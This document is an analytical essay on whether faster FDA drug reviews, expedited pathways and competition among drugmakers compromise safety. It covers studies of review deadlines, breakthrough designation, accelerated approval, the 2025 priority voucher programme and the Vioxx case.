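Two studies published in 2008 examined the length of the review instead of its distance from a deadline, and they reached opposite conclusions. In *The risk we bear*, the economist Mary Olson found that drugs with faster reviews had more serious adverse reactions. Once she allowed for speed, it made little difference whether a drug had come under the user-fee system. Henry Grabowski, who had earlier compared American and British drug development, and Richard Wang found no link between review time and serious adverse events in *Do Faster Food and Drug Administration Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*

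Both studies counted reports of serious harm and adjusted for each drug's novelty, its black-box warnings and how much later it reached patients in the United States than abroad. Olson also adjusted for how widely doctors used each drug and for patients' age, sex and medical conditions.

Olson studied drugs approved from 1990 to 2001, while Grabowski and Wang studied drugs launched from 1992 to 2002. Olson's sample therefore includes more of the slow reviews from before user fees, which makes an effect of speed easier to detect but also makes her result more vulnerable to other changes over the decade. For example, if doctors became more likely to report side effects, newer drugs, which also had faster reviews, would look more dangerous even if review speed had no effect.

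Novelty is another likely source of the disagreement. The FDA gives many novel drugs priority, which shortens their reviews. Both studies also found that novel drugs had more serious adverse events. Because novelty and speed go together so often, the estimated effect of each depends on how the researchers measure the other. If they classify some novel drugs as ordinary, the extra harm from those drugs can look like the result of a fast review. If they define novelty partly by priority status, adjusting for novelty may remove some of the real effect of speed.

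Neither study measures all the harm that faster review might cause. A faster American review can bring a drug to Americans before doctors abroad have used it long enough to notice its dangers. Both studies leave out this effect because they compare drugs with similar gaps between foreign and American launches.

Comparisons of the periods before and after 1992 also disagree. Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, found no significant change in the rate of black-box warnings. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) reported that new warnings and withdrawals rose from 21.2 to 26.7 per 100 drugs.

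Averages like these can hide an effect of deadlines. If deadlines raised the rate of severe problems from 5% to 15% among the 28% of drugs approved near one, and changed nothing for the rest, the overall rate would rise only to 7.8%. With about 300 drugs on each side of 1992, a before-and-after comparison would miss a change of that size more often than not.

### A short review is not always a rushed one

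Nicholas Downing and colleagues examined how long reviews took and how close to the deadline they ended. They followed 222 drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 for a median of 11.7 years. In that time, 32% of the drugs had a safety withdrawal, a new boxed warning or an FDA safety communication, according to Healio (2017). This rate is much higher than Carpenter's, partly because it includes safety communications, which are common and often concern less serious problems. The median time to a drug's first safety event was 4.2 years, so a few more months of review would have been too short to observe most of these problems directly.

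Near-deadline approvals made up 23.6% of the sample. With other factors held constant, these drugs had 1.9 times as many safety events as the rest. Drugs reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer than half as many events as those with longer reviews. Simple drugs are easier to review quickly, so this doesn't show that fast reviews make drugs safer, and the length of a review is a poor measure of haste.

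Suppose the FDA approves two priority drugs after exactly six months. The staff ended one review because they had answered all their questions, and the other because of the deadline, though they wanted another month to work on the label. The measures of speed used by Olson and by Grabowski and Wang don't distinguish between these reviews. Carpenter's measure doesn't either, because both approvals came in the deadline month, so his estimates probably understate the harm done to reviews that were cut short.

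The same distinction applies to the three-month test of an AI model, which could end after six weeks because a second team helped finish it or because a manager stopped it to meet a launch date. User fees brought the FDA both more reviewers and review deadlines, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Carpenter wanted Congress to rely less on deadlines and pay for many more staff. The FDA's one-to-two-month voucher reviews, which began in 2025, could be rushed or simply short, depending on whether reviewers can keep working past the deadline.

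## Studies of expedited pathways

The FDA's ordinary deadlines apply to every new drug. The agency also has several *expedited pathways*, programmes that shorten development or review for selected drugs, mostly those for serious diseases that lack good treatments. The four main pathways save time in different ways.

| Pathway | Start | What the company gets | How it saves time |
|---|---|---|---|
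| Fast track | 1997 | Early contact with the FDA and permission to submit an application in parts | Removes waiting |
| Breakthrough designation | 2012 | Intensive advice from senior FDA staff, plus most fast-track benefits | Adds reviewer effort |
| Priority review | 1992 | A review target of six months instead of ten | Adds reviewer effort |
| Accelerated approval | 1992 | Approval on an indirect measure of benefit, with another trial to follow | Accepts weaker evidence at first |

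An ordinary review starts when the whole application arrives. A company with fast track status can send finished parts early, so reviewers can read the animal results while the last trial is still running. This leaves them less to read after the trial ends, without changing the evidence.

Under priority review, FDA staff read the same evidence in less time, so they have to put the application ahead of others or assign more people to it. If they can do neither, they have to check less.

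Breakthrough designation affects the trials themselves. To qualify, a company must show early evidence that its drug is substantially better than existing treatments. Senior FDA officials then advise it on which patients to enrol, what to measure and whether the trial needs a comparison group. Good advice could prevent the mistakes in choosing doses, patients and measurements that lead to many first refusals. Congress gave the FDA no extra money for this, so the officials' time came from other work, such as generic drugs and manufacturing.

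Accelerated approval lets a company rely on a *surrogate measure*, which predicts a benefit to patients but is not itself a benefit. For example, the FDA can approve an HIV drug because it lowers the amount of virus in the blood, without waiting to see whether patients live longer. The company then has to run a *confirmatory trial* to show that the drug does what the early evidence suggested.

Many drugs use several pathways at once, which makes it hard to measure the effect of any one. *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation* (Chandra, Kao and colleagues, 2022) studied 60 breakthrough drugs. All but one also had priority review, half had fast track status and about a third had accelerated approval.

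### Did breakthrough advice save a year?

Breakthrough drugs took an average of 32.5 months from the start of phase 3 to the application, compared with 49.7 months for other drugs approved between 2006 and 2018. But 57% of the breakthrough drugs were for cancer, compared with 29% of the others, so the gap could reflect differences in the diseases treated.

Chandra and colleagues therefore looked for older drugs that would probably have received the designation if it had existed. They matched drugs on whether they were small molecules or biologics (drugs made from living cells), disease type, boxed warnings, use of the other three pathways, and whether the company was publicly traded. This produced 23 older counterparts for the 60 breakthrough drugs and 109 for 167 newer drugs without the designation.

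The drugs without the breakthrough designation show how development times were changing anyway. Suppose, hypothetically, that they took 10% longer to develop than their older counterparts, while breakthrough drugs took 15% less time than theirs. The estimated effect of the designation would be 0.85 divided by 1.10, or 0.77, which is a 23% cut in development time. The study's actual estimate is also 23%, whether development time is measured from phase 2 or phase 3.

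Since the designation cut the time by 23%, the 32.5 months would have been about 42 without it (32.5 divided by 0.77), a saving of roughly ten months. A simpler version of the analysis gave a saving of 356 days. Chandra and colleagues estimated that the shorter phase 3 saved just over $5 million in trial costs. At the Tufts Center's estimate of $15 million in sales a month, ten months would also bring forward about $150 million in sales, so most of the value to the company comes from selling the drug sooner.

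The estimate is imprecise. From the start of phase 3, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 42% cut to a 2% increase, so the result is statistically significant at the 10% level but not the 5% level. From the start of phase 2, the interval runs from a 38% cut to a 4% cut.

Fast track offers nearly everything that breakthrough designation does except the intensive advice and the commitment of senior staff. Chandra and colleagues found no fall in development times among fast-track drugs after 2012, which supports the idea that advice made the difference.

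They also concluded that the designation helped inexperienced companies most, which would make sense if those companies knew less about what the FDA wanted. Measured from the start of phase 3, the cut was 40% for companies with few earlier approvals in the same field and 20% for the rest. But a gap that size could easily be due to chance, and it reverses when measured from phase 2, where the cut was 25% for the less experienced companies and 37% for the rest.

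A larger problem is that the researchers could not match drugs on how well they worked. The FDA gives the designation to drugs with unusually strong early results. Trials can confirm a benefit sooner for a drug that shrinks most patients' tumours than for one that helps a few, with or without advice. Some of the 23 older drugs may have seemed comparable but worked less well.

Stern (2024), by a member of the same research team, partly addressed this by using comparison drugs that FDA experts had picked. The study estimated that the designation cut late-stage development time by 30%. Experts can consider a drug's promise, which a matching formula cannot, but they also know how each drug turned out. The 30% covers a different period from the 23%, running from a company's meeting with the FDA at the end of phase 2 until approval, so it is not a direct check on that figure. The period includes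 the review, so if fewer of the comparison drugs had priority review, some of the time saved would be due to priority review.

### Trials that had already begun

Advice on how to design a trial helps little once the trial has started. *Assessing the Impact of US Food and Drug Administration Breakthrough Therapy Designation* (2021) looked at 116 pivotal trials (those that supported approval) for breakthrough drugs approved between 2013 and 2018. Of these, 96 (83%) were already under way or finished when the company received the designation.

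Twenty trials of drugs with the designation were more than eight months shorter than trials of drugs without it. If the designation caused all of that difference and had no effect on the other 96 trials, it shortened trials by about six weeks on average. That is far less than the ten months or more that Chandra and colleagues' results imply.

The designation could still speed up a trial that has begun. FDA staff might answer a company's questions sooner, or agree that interim results are strong enough for an application. Chandra and colleagues also found the largest effect among drugs whose phase 3 trials began after designation, which is what we would expect if the FDA's advice helped. But the 2021 study suggests that highly effective drugs may both receive the designation early and need shorter trials. The designation probably saves some time, especially when it comes early, but the estimates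 of 23% and 30% are more likely to be too high than too low.

The two studies also disagree about whether breakthrough drugs reach the market on weaker evidence because of the designation. Chandra and colleagues found that phase 3 trials of breakthrough drugs were 16 percentage points less likely to assign patients to treatments at random, and 45 points less likely to be double-blind, meaning that neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting the drug. Both practices protect against bias. The 2021 study compared trials that began before designation with those that began after it, and found no difference in several features, including size and the use of a single group of patients. It concluded that the type of disease probably explains the less rigorous designs. But the later group had only 20 trials, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

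Neither study settles whether the designation leads to smaller trials. Chandra and colleagues detected no effect on phase 3 enrolment, but their results are compatible with anything from about 980 fewer patients to 810 more, against an average of 1,016. These figures assume that their table swapped its columns for patients and trial sites, as it appears to have done, since it lists an average of 109 patients and 1,016 sites.

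The legal standard for approval is the same with or without the designation. Chandra and colleagues point out that a comparison group may add little when doctors already know how a disease progresses without treatment, and that patients may be more willing to join a trial where everyone gets the new drug. That is a good argument for a cancer drug that makes tumours disappear, but a weaker one for a drug that relieves pain, because patients who know they are taking it may report feeling better even if it does not work.

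### How much harm the study could have missed

In the first six months after approval, breakthrough drugs had more than four times as many reported side effects, relative to use, as other drugs. After matching and adjusting for drug and disease, Chandra and colleagues found no statistically significant difference.

The researchers' figures do not rule out a large increase in reports. At six months, the best estimate was 7% fewer reports, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 71% fewer to almost three times as many. At four months, the best estimate was about twice as many reports, with an interval from 36% fewer to seven times as many. The researchers write that they can rule out an increase of more than 20%, but the intervals in their table do not support this.

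Six months is also a short time to look for harm. In the study by Downing and colleagues, the median time from approval to a drug's first safety event was 4.2 years. Chandra and colleagues stopped at six months because the FDA often approves a second use for a drug after that, which makes it hard to tell which patients the reports concern. Their result is therefore best read as providing no evidence about rare or slow harms. *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation* (Chandra, Kao and colleagues, 2026), the published version, reports the same result.

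### Approval first, proof later

Accelerated approval trades evidence for time more openly than the other expedited pathways. Suppose it takes one year to find out whether a cancer drug shrinks tumours and three years to find out whether patients live longer. Approval after the first year gives patients access two years sooner. Doctors still learn whether the drug extends survival in year three if the company is already running the survival trial, but they wait until year four if it starts that trial only after approval.

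The wait can easily become longer. Once a drug is on sale, patients have less reason to join a trial in which half of them would not get it. The company also has less reason to hurry, because a good result would only let it keep selling the drug, while a bad one could end sales.

In 2024, Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff reported in the medical journal *JAMA* on 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. More than five years after accelerated approval, confirmatory trials had shown that 20 of them (43%) helped patients live longer or better. The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 to regular approval, so at least nine conversions relied on weaker evidence of benefit, such as delayed tumour growth. Ten uses had been withdrawn and seven were still unresolved.

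According to these figures, patients often took the drugs for years before anyone knew whether they helped. A drug without proof of benefit may still work, though, and a surrogate endpoint that fails for one cancer may be reliable for another.

Late trials added to the problem. In 2022 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, found 104 applications with unfinished confirmatory trials. For 35 of them, at least one trial was past its original completion date, in some cases by more than five years.

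Congress responded in December 2022 with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. The FDA can now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before accelerated approval. The agency must set conditions for the trial, which can include a target completion date, by the date of approval. Companies must report progress about every six months. The law also gave the FDA a quicker procedure for withdrawing a drug if the trial fails or the company does not pursue it diligently.

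Requiring the trial to start first may add some serial delay, since a company has to write a plan, open sites and begin enrolling patients. In the cancer example, a company that takes three months to do this after getting the tumour results would launch three months later. A company that prepares during the first trial would lose no time, but it would waste the money it spent preparing if the drug failed.

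### Reviews in one to two months

In June 2025 the FDA announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which gives selected drugs a much faster review. The target is a decision in one to two months, according to the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*. A drug can qualify by meeting a medical need, but also by being affordable or made in the United States. Companies can't sell these vouchers, unlike priority review vouchers, which trade for about $200 million.

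Some of the time saved comes from starting earlier. In *The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Pilot Program*, FDA asks companies to send manufacturing data and a proposed label at least 60 days before the rest of the application. This lets reviewers do some of their work before the full application arrives, as fast track does. The official review time therefore understates the total time they spend on the drug.

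The early reviews were quick, though not always as quick as promised. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* counted the days from submission to approval for three products:

| Product | Use | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Wegovy, higher dose | Weight loss | 54 |
| Tecvayli with Darzalex | Multiple myeloma, a blood cancer | 90 |
| Hernexeos | Lung cancer | 104 |

BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA's New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* reported that the FDA had approved all of these within two months. The difference arises because FDA commissioner Marty Makary counted from the date the agency accepted an application, which is usually about two months after submission.

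Even 104 days is about two and a half months shorter than a six-month priority review. But all three approvals were for new doses, combinations or uses of drugs already on the market, so reviewers already knew a good deal about them. Perrone (2026) reports in *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns* that FDA staff also deliberately chose some early candidates that they could check quickly. The times are therefore weak evidence of how long a careful review of an entirely new drug would take.

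The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI, 2026), a consumer group, found that the first seven approvals came an average of 102 days after the FDA announced each voucher. It also found that at least nine of the 22 drugs with vouchers were already in another expedited or special programme. For drugs that already had priority review, the voucher could save only the difference between six months and the new target.

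### When reviewers had doubts

A one-month target would be most dangerous if reviewers had to meet it regardless of what they found, but in at least some cases they did not have to. Reuters, citing internal documents, reported that the FDA had begun at least seven voucher reviews by January 2026 and that four had been delayed by weeks or more.

FDA reviewers had planned to decide by 21 November 2025 whether Sanofi could sell its diabetes drug Tzield to a new group of patients. They postponed the decision after reports of a seizure, a blood clot and a death that the FDA considered related to treatment, and it was still pending in March. Reviewers also took longer over Disc Medicine's bitopertin, a drug for a rare disorder that makes sunlight painful. They questioned whether the trials had reliably measured pain-free time in the sun and whether patients might abuse the drug. The FDA refused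 to approve it in February after about four months.

Holly Fernandez Lynch, a health policy professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Reuters that the delays were a good sign. Commenting on the refusal, Peter Pitts, a former FDA official, told BioSpace that a faster review did not guarantee approval. They are right that the target did not force approval in these cases, but other reviews suggest that it put pressure on staff.

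The clearest example is Eli Lilly's weight-loss pill, orforglipron. Perrone reported that Lilly wanted the FDA to spend one week, instead of the usual 60 days, checking that the application was complete, and that the company and the agency settled on two weeks. One person involved said that important chemistry data appeared to be missing, and that a senior official told reviewers they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound. If so, the shorter check may have removed more than waiting, although 60 days is a long time to look for missing files. The FDA later approved the pill.

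Perrone spoke to seven current or recently departed FDA employees, all anonymous. They said that a committee of senior officials voted on approval and staff reviewers had no vote. Two senior officials had declined to sign approvals because of legal doubts. The FDA publicly describes a different process, in which review teams make independent recommendations, there is a discussion with senior leaders, and the centre that normally handles the product makes the final decision. It also says that voucher drugs have to meet the same legal requirements as any other.

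Makary defended the programme as an experiment. "We've got to try new things," he said, as quoted in Axios' *FDA chief's bid to speed drug reviews hits turbulence* (2026). Dan Troy, a former chief lawyer at the FDA, thought the commissioner had broad legal power to reorganise reviews but expected the programme to be short-lived because no regulation had established it.

Critics doubted that reviews this fast could be thorough. Kesselheim, who also worked on the accelerated approval study, told Perrone that the FDA lacked the resources to do its usual detailed review in one to two months. Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", RAPS reported. Richard Pazdur, a former head of the agency's drug centre, wanted the FDA to look for parts of the review that it could do more efficiently instead of starting from a target,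 according to Bloomberg Law's *Former FDA Drug Chief Warns About Focus on Speed in Voucher Plan*.

The programme may also have slowed other reviews. The drug centre had lost about a fifth of its staff in a year, and American Action Forum's *Assessing the FDA’s Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher Program* warned that voucher drugs would draw experienced reviewers away from other applications. If that happened, some of the time that voucher companies gained came from longer waits for patients who needed other drugs. User fees avoided this problem by paying for more reviewers.

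McGovern (2026) reports in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that by November 2026 the FDA had approved 12 of the 22 voucher drugs, that nine were still in the programme, and that several approvals came at least eight months sooner. That comparison must be with a standard review, because a priority review takes only six to eight months.

Twelve approvals are too few to show whether the reviews were safe. If 5% of such drugs eventually have a severe safety problem, there is a 54% chance that none of the 12 will. If rushed reviews triple the rate to 15%, the chance is still 14%. The first of these approvals was in December 2025, so most problems would not have appeared yet.

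The FDA has awarded no new vouchers since Makary left in May 2026. In November, Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the programme, but an HHS spokesperson said it was continuing and that officials were refining it based on comments from a public hearing. The council of senior officials did not vet the two most recently approved drugs. One of them, the pancreatic cancer drug daraxonrasib, took about as long to approve as breakthrough cancer drugs usually do.

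Career scientists now set the pace for the nine remaining drugs. The FDA still has no permanent commissioner to decide what happens to the programme, because the White House withdrew its nominee, Heidi Overton. Gardner (2026) reported the withdrawal on 18 November in *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton*.

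## How rival drugmakers behave

The FDA controls the pace of a review, but companies decide which drugs to test, how long to test them and what to do when a rival succeeds or fails. The race models predict that firms with close rivals will hurry and skimp on safety. Drugmakers often develop competing drugs at the same time, but it is harder to show that this makes them test less, partly because the FDA requires tests before they can sell a drug.

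### Races that start before anyone has won

DiMasi and Faden (2011), in *Competitiveness in follow-on drug R&D*, examined patent filings and development histories from five decades. They concluded that most "me-too" drugs, which work in the same way as one already on sale, were losers in a race to market, not the copies of proven successes that critics often describe. The American drug industry's trade association paid for part of the study, and the conclusion suits its members.

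Later figures from the Tufts Center point the same way. They cover 40 drug classes and show how far the later drugs had got when the FDA approved the first one. Mezher (2015), in *Competition Quickly Follows First-In-Class Approvals*, gives the shares:

| Stage the later drugs had reached | First drug approved 1998–2011 | First drug approved 2005–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| At least phase 1 | 66% | 90% |
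| At least phase 2 | 60% | 83% |
| At least phase 3 | 42% | 57% |

Half of the later drugs in a class arrived within 2.7 years of the first, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Tufts CSDD says drug companies are in competitive development races* (2015). The median drug takes 8.3 years from its first human trial to approval, so a typical later drug must have entered human trials more than five years before the first was approved. DiMasi told Pharmalot that once a class has approved drugs, "it's almost too late for a company to start development".

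The table exaggerates how much closer these races have become. The Tufts count seems to have stopped in 2014. If so, a class that opened in 2010 could include only followers that arrived within about four years, and any drug that quick would already have been in trials when the class opened. The count therefore misses slower followers in the recent classes, which raises the figures in the last column. The same problem affects the reported fall in the typical gap from 2.7 to 2.3 years.

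Companies can also develop similar drugs at the same time without reacting to each other. DiMasi's explanation is that scientific advances often lead several of them to the same idea at about the same time. In *Racing to Invest?*, Cockburn and Henderson used internal records from ten large drugmakers to test whether firms raise their research spending in response to their rivals. They found only a weak link between the firms' investments after allowing for scientific opportunity. So the word "race" may describe when companies pursue projects better than why their managers pursue them.

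### Drugs that take too long to test

Drugmakers can avoid a long safety or effectiveness trial by choosing a product that does not need one. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) looks for this behavior in cancer research, where trials usually have to show that patients live longer. These trials take a long time when patients already survive for many years.

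For example, a private company funded a prostate cancer trial that took three years and followed patients for a median of 12.8 months. It tested a treatment for cancer that had spread. The US National Cancer Institute funded a trial of a treatment for prostate cancer that had not spread, which took 18 years and followed patients for a median of 9.1 years.

The same pattern appears across cancer research. Between 1973 and 2011, researchers ran nearly 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread, where about 10% of patients survive for five years. They ran about 6,000 for localised cancers, where about 70% do, and only about 500 on preventing cancer.

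Budish and his co-authors tested whether early cancers get fewer trials because they offer fewer scientific opportunities. They looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, for which the FDA accepts surrogate measures such as blood counts, so trials can be short even when patients have good survival prospects. These cancers had 112% more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate, and the number did not fall as survival improved. Among cancers that kill quickly, where a surrogate saves little time, blood cancers had no more trials than the rest. This is good evidence that the length of the trial itself discourages researchers.

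Public funders also prefer quick results, which is reasonable because patients benefit sooner, but private companies reacted more strongly. When five-year survival was ten percentage points higher, there were 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials, and the number of private trials fell by about a further 4.4%. About half of the trials had no recorded sponsor, so this comparison is less certain than the one with blood cancers.

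Budish and colleagues estimated that each extra year before a drug can go on sale cuts research investment by 7–23%. They put the loss from long trials at 890,000 life-years among Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003. They could not tell from their data whether the cause was impatient managers or patents that run down during trials. Either would give a company reason to avoid an 18-year trial even if it had no competitors.

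Review times may have a similar effect. *Regulatory Review Time and Pharmaceutical R&D* (Chorniy, Bailey and colleagues, 2019) compared how long the FDA took to approve drugs for various diseases from 1999 to 2005 with the number of drugs in development for those diseases in 2006. Where reviews had taken 78 days longer (rounded to three months in the summary), companies had one fewer drug in development, out of an average of 9.6. The paper also reports that doubling the review time goes with about six fewer drugs, but its coefficient implies 4.4 (6.39 × ln 2).

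This estimate is much less secure than the cancer one. Given the margin of error, one fewer drug could correspond to anywhere from six weeks to a year of extra review. Difficult diseases may also both slow reviewers and discourage companies. Chorniy and colleagues tried to allow for this by counting the pages of FDA paperwork for each drug, but that is a crude measure of difficulty. Many of the drugs in trials in 2006 had entered development before these reviews ended, so their makers could not have been responding to how long the reviews took.

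The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. By Chorniy's formula, a year of extra review would remove 3.7 of the 9.6 drugs, or 38%, well above the 7–23% for a year of delay in cancer research. If anything, a year of review should discourage companies less than a year of trials, because patent extensions restore all of the review time but only half of the testing time. So some of the 38% probably reflects differences between diseases.

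### When it pays to come second

Delay can also discourage companies from going first. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Dora Stern found that the first company to bring a new kind of high-risk medical device to the FDA waited 34% longer for approval than the companies that followed it, a difference of 7.2 months. That implies about 28 months for the pioneer and 21 for a follower. Earlier studies of drugs had found shorter waits for the first entrant.

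If a second company applies on the day the FDA approves the pioneer's device, the pioneer has the market to itself for 21 months. The pioneer would have had 28 months if the FDA had taken as long to review the second device as the first. The pioneer therefore loses both by starting to sell later and by having less time without a competitor. In an online discussion of her research at IGERT Video Hall, Stern said this made a very novel technology less valuable in devices than in other industries.

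The extra wait of 7.2 months had little to do with how novel the technology was, and it shrank considerably when the FDA published objective guidelines on what it wanted to see. This suggests that the FDA spent much of that time deciding how to judge the device, and that followers benefited from those decisions without having to wait for them. Stern estimated that the delay accounted for at least 7% of the total cost of bringing such a device to market. Small companies were less likely to be pioneers, perhaps because they can least afford the delay.

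A drugmaker that expects to pay for working out the tests may prefer to let another company do it. Published guidelines weaken the incentive to leave this work to others, without removing any of the tests.

### Hasty deals and rivals' failures

Direct evidence of haste comes from companies whose drugs have just failed. Hermosilla (2021), in *Rushed Innovation*, studied what large drugmakers do after one of their drugs fails in phase 3. Many license a replacement, which means buying the right to develop another company's drug. His summary, *Negative Shocks May Hit Twice in Pharmaceutical Development* (2020), describes a sample of 20 companies and about 400 failures between 2000 and 2015. Licensing roughly doubled in the year after a failure, although a deal normally takes most of a year or longer to arrange.

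Drugs from these deals were about 10% less likely to reach the market than drugs licensed at other times. If that is a relative reduction and the usual chance is 11.8%, DiMasi's figure for drugs entering human trials, these drugs would have a 10.6% chance. Hermosilla suspects that companies hurried the last stage of negotiation and signed worse contracts. They might also have knowingly accepted weaker drugs to fill a gap. Either way, they were reacting to their own failure rather than to a rival's progress, and any work they hurried was checking a purchase, not testing a drug in patients.

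Companies become more cautious when a rival's drug fails. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) followed drugs in phase 2 trials between 1997 and 2014. A competitor's exit leaves more of the market for everyone else, but it may also mean that its approach does not work. When the failed drug used the same technology against the same disease, companies became more than twice as likely to abandon their own project. When it used the same technology against a different disease, the rate of abandonment rose by 18%. When it used a different technology against the same disease, the rate did not change on average.

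Drugmakers in Krieger's study were quicker to stop a project when a rival's similar drug had failed, though those with drugs already in the final stage of trials reacted less. So the companies treated a rival's failure mainly as information about their own drug. Krieger estimated that without this information they would have run phase 2 trials for another 1,683 project-quarters, at a cost of more than $2 billion. The volunteers in the race experiment, by contrast, tended to copy a rival who took risks.

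Companies can learn from a failure only if they hear about it. In 2017 a US rule strengthened the duty to publish trial results. Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues found in *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* that the share of unsuccessful phase 2 trials with published results rose from 60% to 75%. But the median phase 2 trial also lengthened from about 700 days to about 900, and companies took longer to move from phase 1 to phase 2.

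A before-and-after comparison cannot show that the rule caused this, and some of the later trials overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic. A more persuasive result is that after 2017, companies became less likely to start a phase 2 trial when many related trials had finished but not yet reported results, perhaps because they were waiting for those results. This pattern did not appear before 2017. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that can see each other's progress hold back because they fear setting off a race. Cunningham and colleagues describe a less cooperative reason for holding back, which is that each company hopes another will pay for the experiment.

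None of these studies measures whether a company with a close rival does less safety testing than one without. The available evidence on that question is mostly individual cases, and the best known is Vioxx.

### Vioxx and Celebrex

Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen can cause bleeding ulcers. In the 1990s several companies developed drugs meant to relieve arthritis pain without this danger. The FDA approved Celebrex, which Searle sold with Pfizer, on 31 December 1998, and Merck's Vioxx less than five months later, on 20 May 1999. Both reviews took about six months, the target for priority drugs, so both fall into the near-deadline group that Carpenter associated with later safety problems.

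The trials before approval mainly measured pain and looked for ulcers, and were far too small to settle whether the drugs caused heart attacks. A later trial found about 1.5 heart attacks, strokes and similar events for every 100 patients who took Vioxx for a year, compared with 0.78 on a placebo. The international minimum for testing long-term drugs is 600 patients treated for six months, 100 of them for a full year, which adds up to 350 patient-years. At those rates, 350 patient-years would produce about five events with Vioxx and three without it, a difference that could easily be chance. A trial would need about 3,400 patient-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Merck tested more people than the minimum, but far fewer than such a trial would need.

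Competition then produced some of the missing evidence. Both drugs still carried the standard ulcer warning, and whichever company got it removed would have a strong selling point. Each company ran a trial with about 8,000 patients. In Merck's trial, VIGOR, 56 patients on Vioxx had serious stomach problems, compared with 121 on naproxen, but 20 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen. The journal article, published in November 2000, left out three of the 20 heart attacks.

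Merck argued that naproxen had protected patients' hearts, but VIGOR had no placebo group to test that claim. The Celebrex trial, CLASS, allowed patients to take low-dose aspirin, which protects the heart but irritates the stomach, so the trial was less likely to reveal either a heart risk or a stomach benefit. Its published report covered only the first six months. Over the full trial, Celebrex showed no clear advantage in serious ulcer complications.

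The FDA and Merck did not agree on new wording about heart attacks for the Vioxx label until April 2002, two years after Merck had the first results of the VIGOR trial. The decisive evidence came from a Merck trial that compared Vioxx with a placebo for up to three years to see whether it prevented growths in the bowel. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004 after the trial showed that Vioxx roughly doubled the heart risk. That December, a similar trial found a heart risk with high doses of Celebrex. Celebrex stayed on the market with a stronger warning, and in 2016 a trial of 24,000 patients found that moderate doses were no worse for the heart than ibuprofen or naproxen.

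Rivalry increased the harm from Vioxx. In 2000 Merck spent about $160 million advertising it to American consumers, and many people who took it had little risk of ulcers and could have used an older drug. But rivalry probably doesn't explain why the heart risk took so long to establish. Merck could have started a placebo-controlled heart trial in 2000 while still selling Vioxx, so the trial would have added overhead but no serial delay. The trial was unattractive because a bad result would have threatened sales of a drug that earned $2.5 billion in 2003, and a company with no competitor would have had even more sales to protect.

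### Speed above a floor

Merck and Searle could not have reached the market sooner by skipping phase 3, because the FDA requires the same kind of evidence from every company. Most of the delay from testing is therefore shared among rivals, and a shared delay costs each firm far less than one it bears alone.

Because the FDA can refuse an application, cutting corners can also delay approval. Suppose a company could save three months by skipping a dose study. Among drugs that the FDA first refuses and later approves, the median extra wait is 435 days. Skipping the study therefore saves time on average only if it raises the chance of a refusal by less than 21 percentage points (91 days divided by 435). Some refused drugs never reach the market, so the real limit is lower. A company confident of its dose might still take the risk, but it can't gain time by submitting plainly inadequate trials.

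Rivals can still compete to get through the process faster by opening more trial sites, buying a priority review voucher or pressing the agency to hurry. In a recent example, Novo Nordisk won approval for a pill version of Wegovy, its weight-loss drug, in December 2025, ahead of Eli Lilly's orforglipron. A company in second place has an obvious motive to press for a shorter review, as Lilly did, though Perrone's reporting does not establish that Novo's lead was the reason. Lilly had already run its trials, but if its application really lacked chemistry data, the pressure had affected the minimum requirements for approval.

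Other things besides approval before sale keep products safe. Rogers's *Regulating the Innovators* studies medical devices for which the FDA had relaxed its approval rules. More companies entered the market and innovation increased, but severe adverse events did not. Those events declined for mature technologies and where companies faced a greater risk of lawsuits. This result makes sense for products whose failures are easy to see and trace to the maker. But Vioxx caused heart attacks in people who were often old enough to have them anyway, so doctors could not tell from a single patient that the drug was to blame.

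When companies do cut effort, they often cut it from work that approval does not depend on. Confirmatory trials run years late once a drug is on sale. Before the 2017 rule, companies left almost a third of finished phase 2 trials unpublished after two years. A 2024 study by Kao, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that companies withhold results after a competitor's drug wins approval. Before approval, the FDA can make a company do a study by refusing to let it sell the drug. Vioxx was already on the market during the argument over its label, and the agency had no power to order a change. Congress gave it that power in 2007, along with the power to require new safety studies of drugs already on sale.

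## COVID-19 vaccines as a case report

In 2020 the US government tried to cut years from the development of a COVID-19 vaccine while keeping the large trials that show whether a vaccine is safe. The disease had killed about 449,000 Americans by early February 2021, so every month mattered. Moderna, which had never sold a product, settled its vaccine's design on 13 January 2020, and the FDA authorised the vaccine 340 days later, on 18 December. Vaccines had traditionally taken more than ten years, according to *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines*, and *Disease X ver1.0* puts the previous record at five years.

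A single case has no comparison group, and many things changed at once, so nobody can say how many months each change saved. But the dates show which steps took less time than usual.

### Two schedules

The usual lengths of the trial phases and the review in this table are the FDA's figures for drugs in general.

| Step | Usual schedule | Moderna's vaccine | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design, laboratory and animal work | Years | 13 January to 16 March 2020 | Shortened |
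| Phase 1 | Several months | From 16 March | Overlapped with phases 2 and 3 |
| Phase 2 | Several months to 2 years | From 29 May | Overlapped with phase 3 |
| Phase 3, up to the main result | 1–4 years | 27 July to 30 November | Shortened, at full size |
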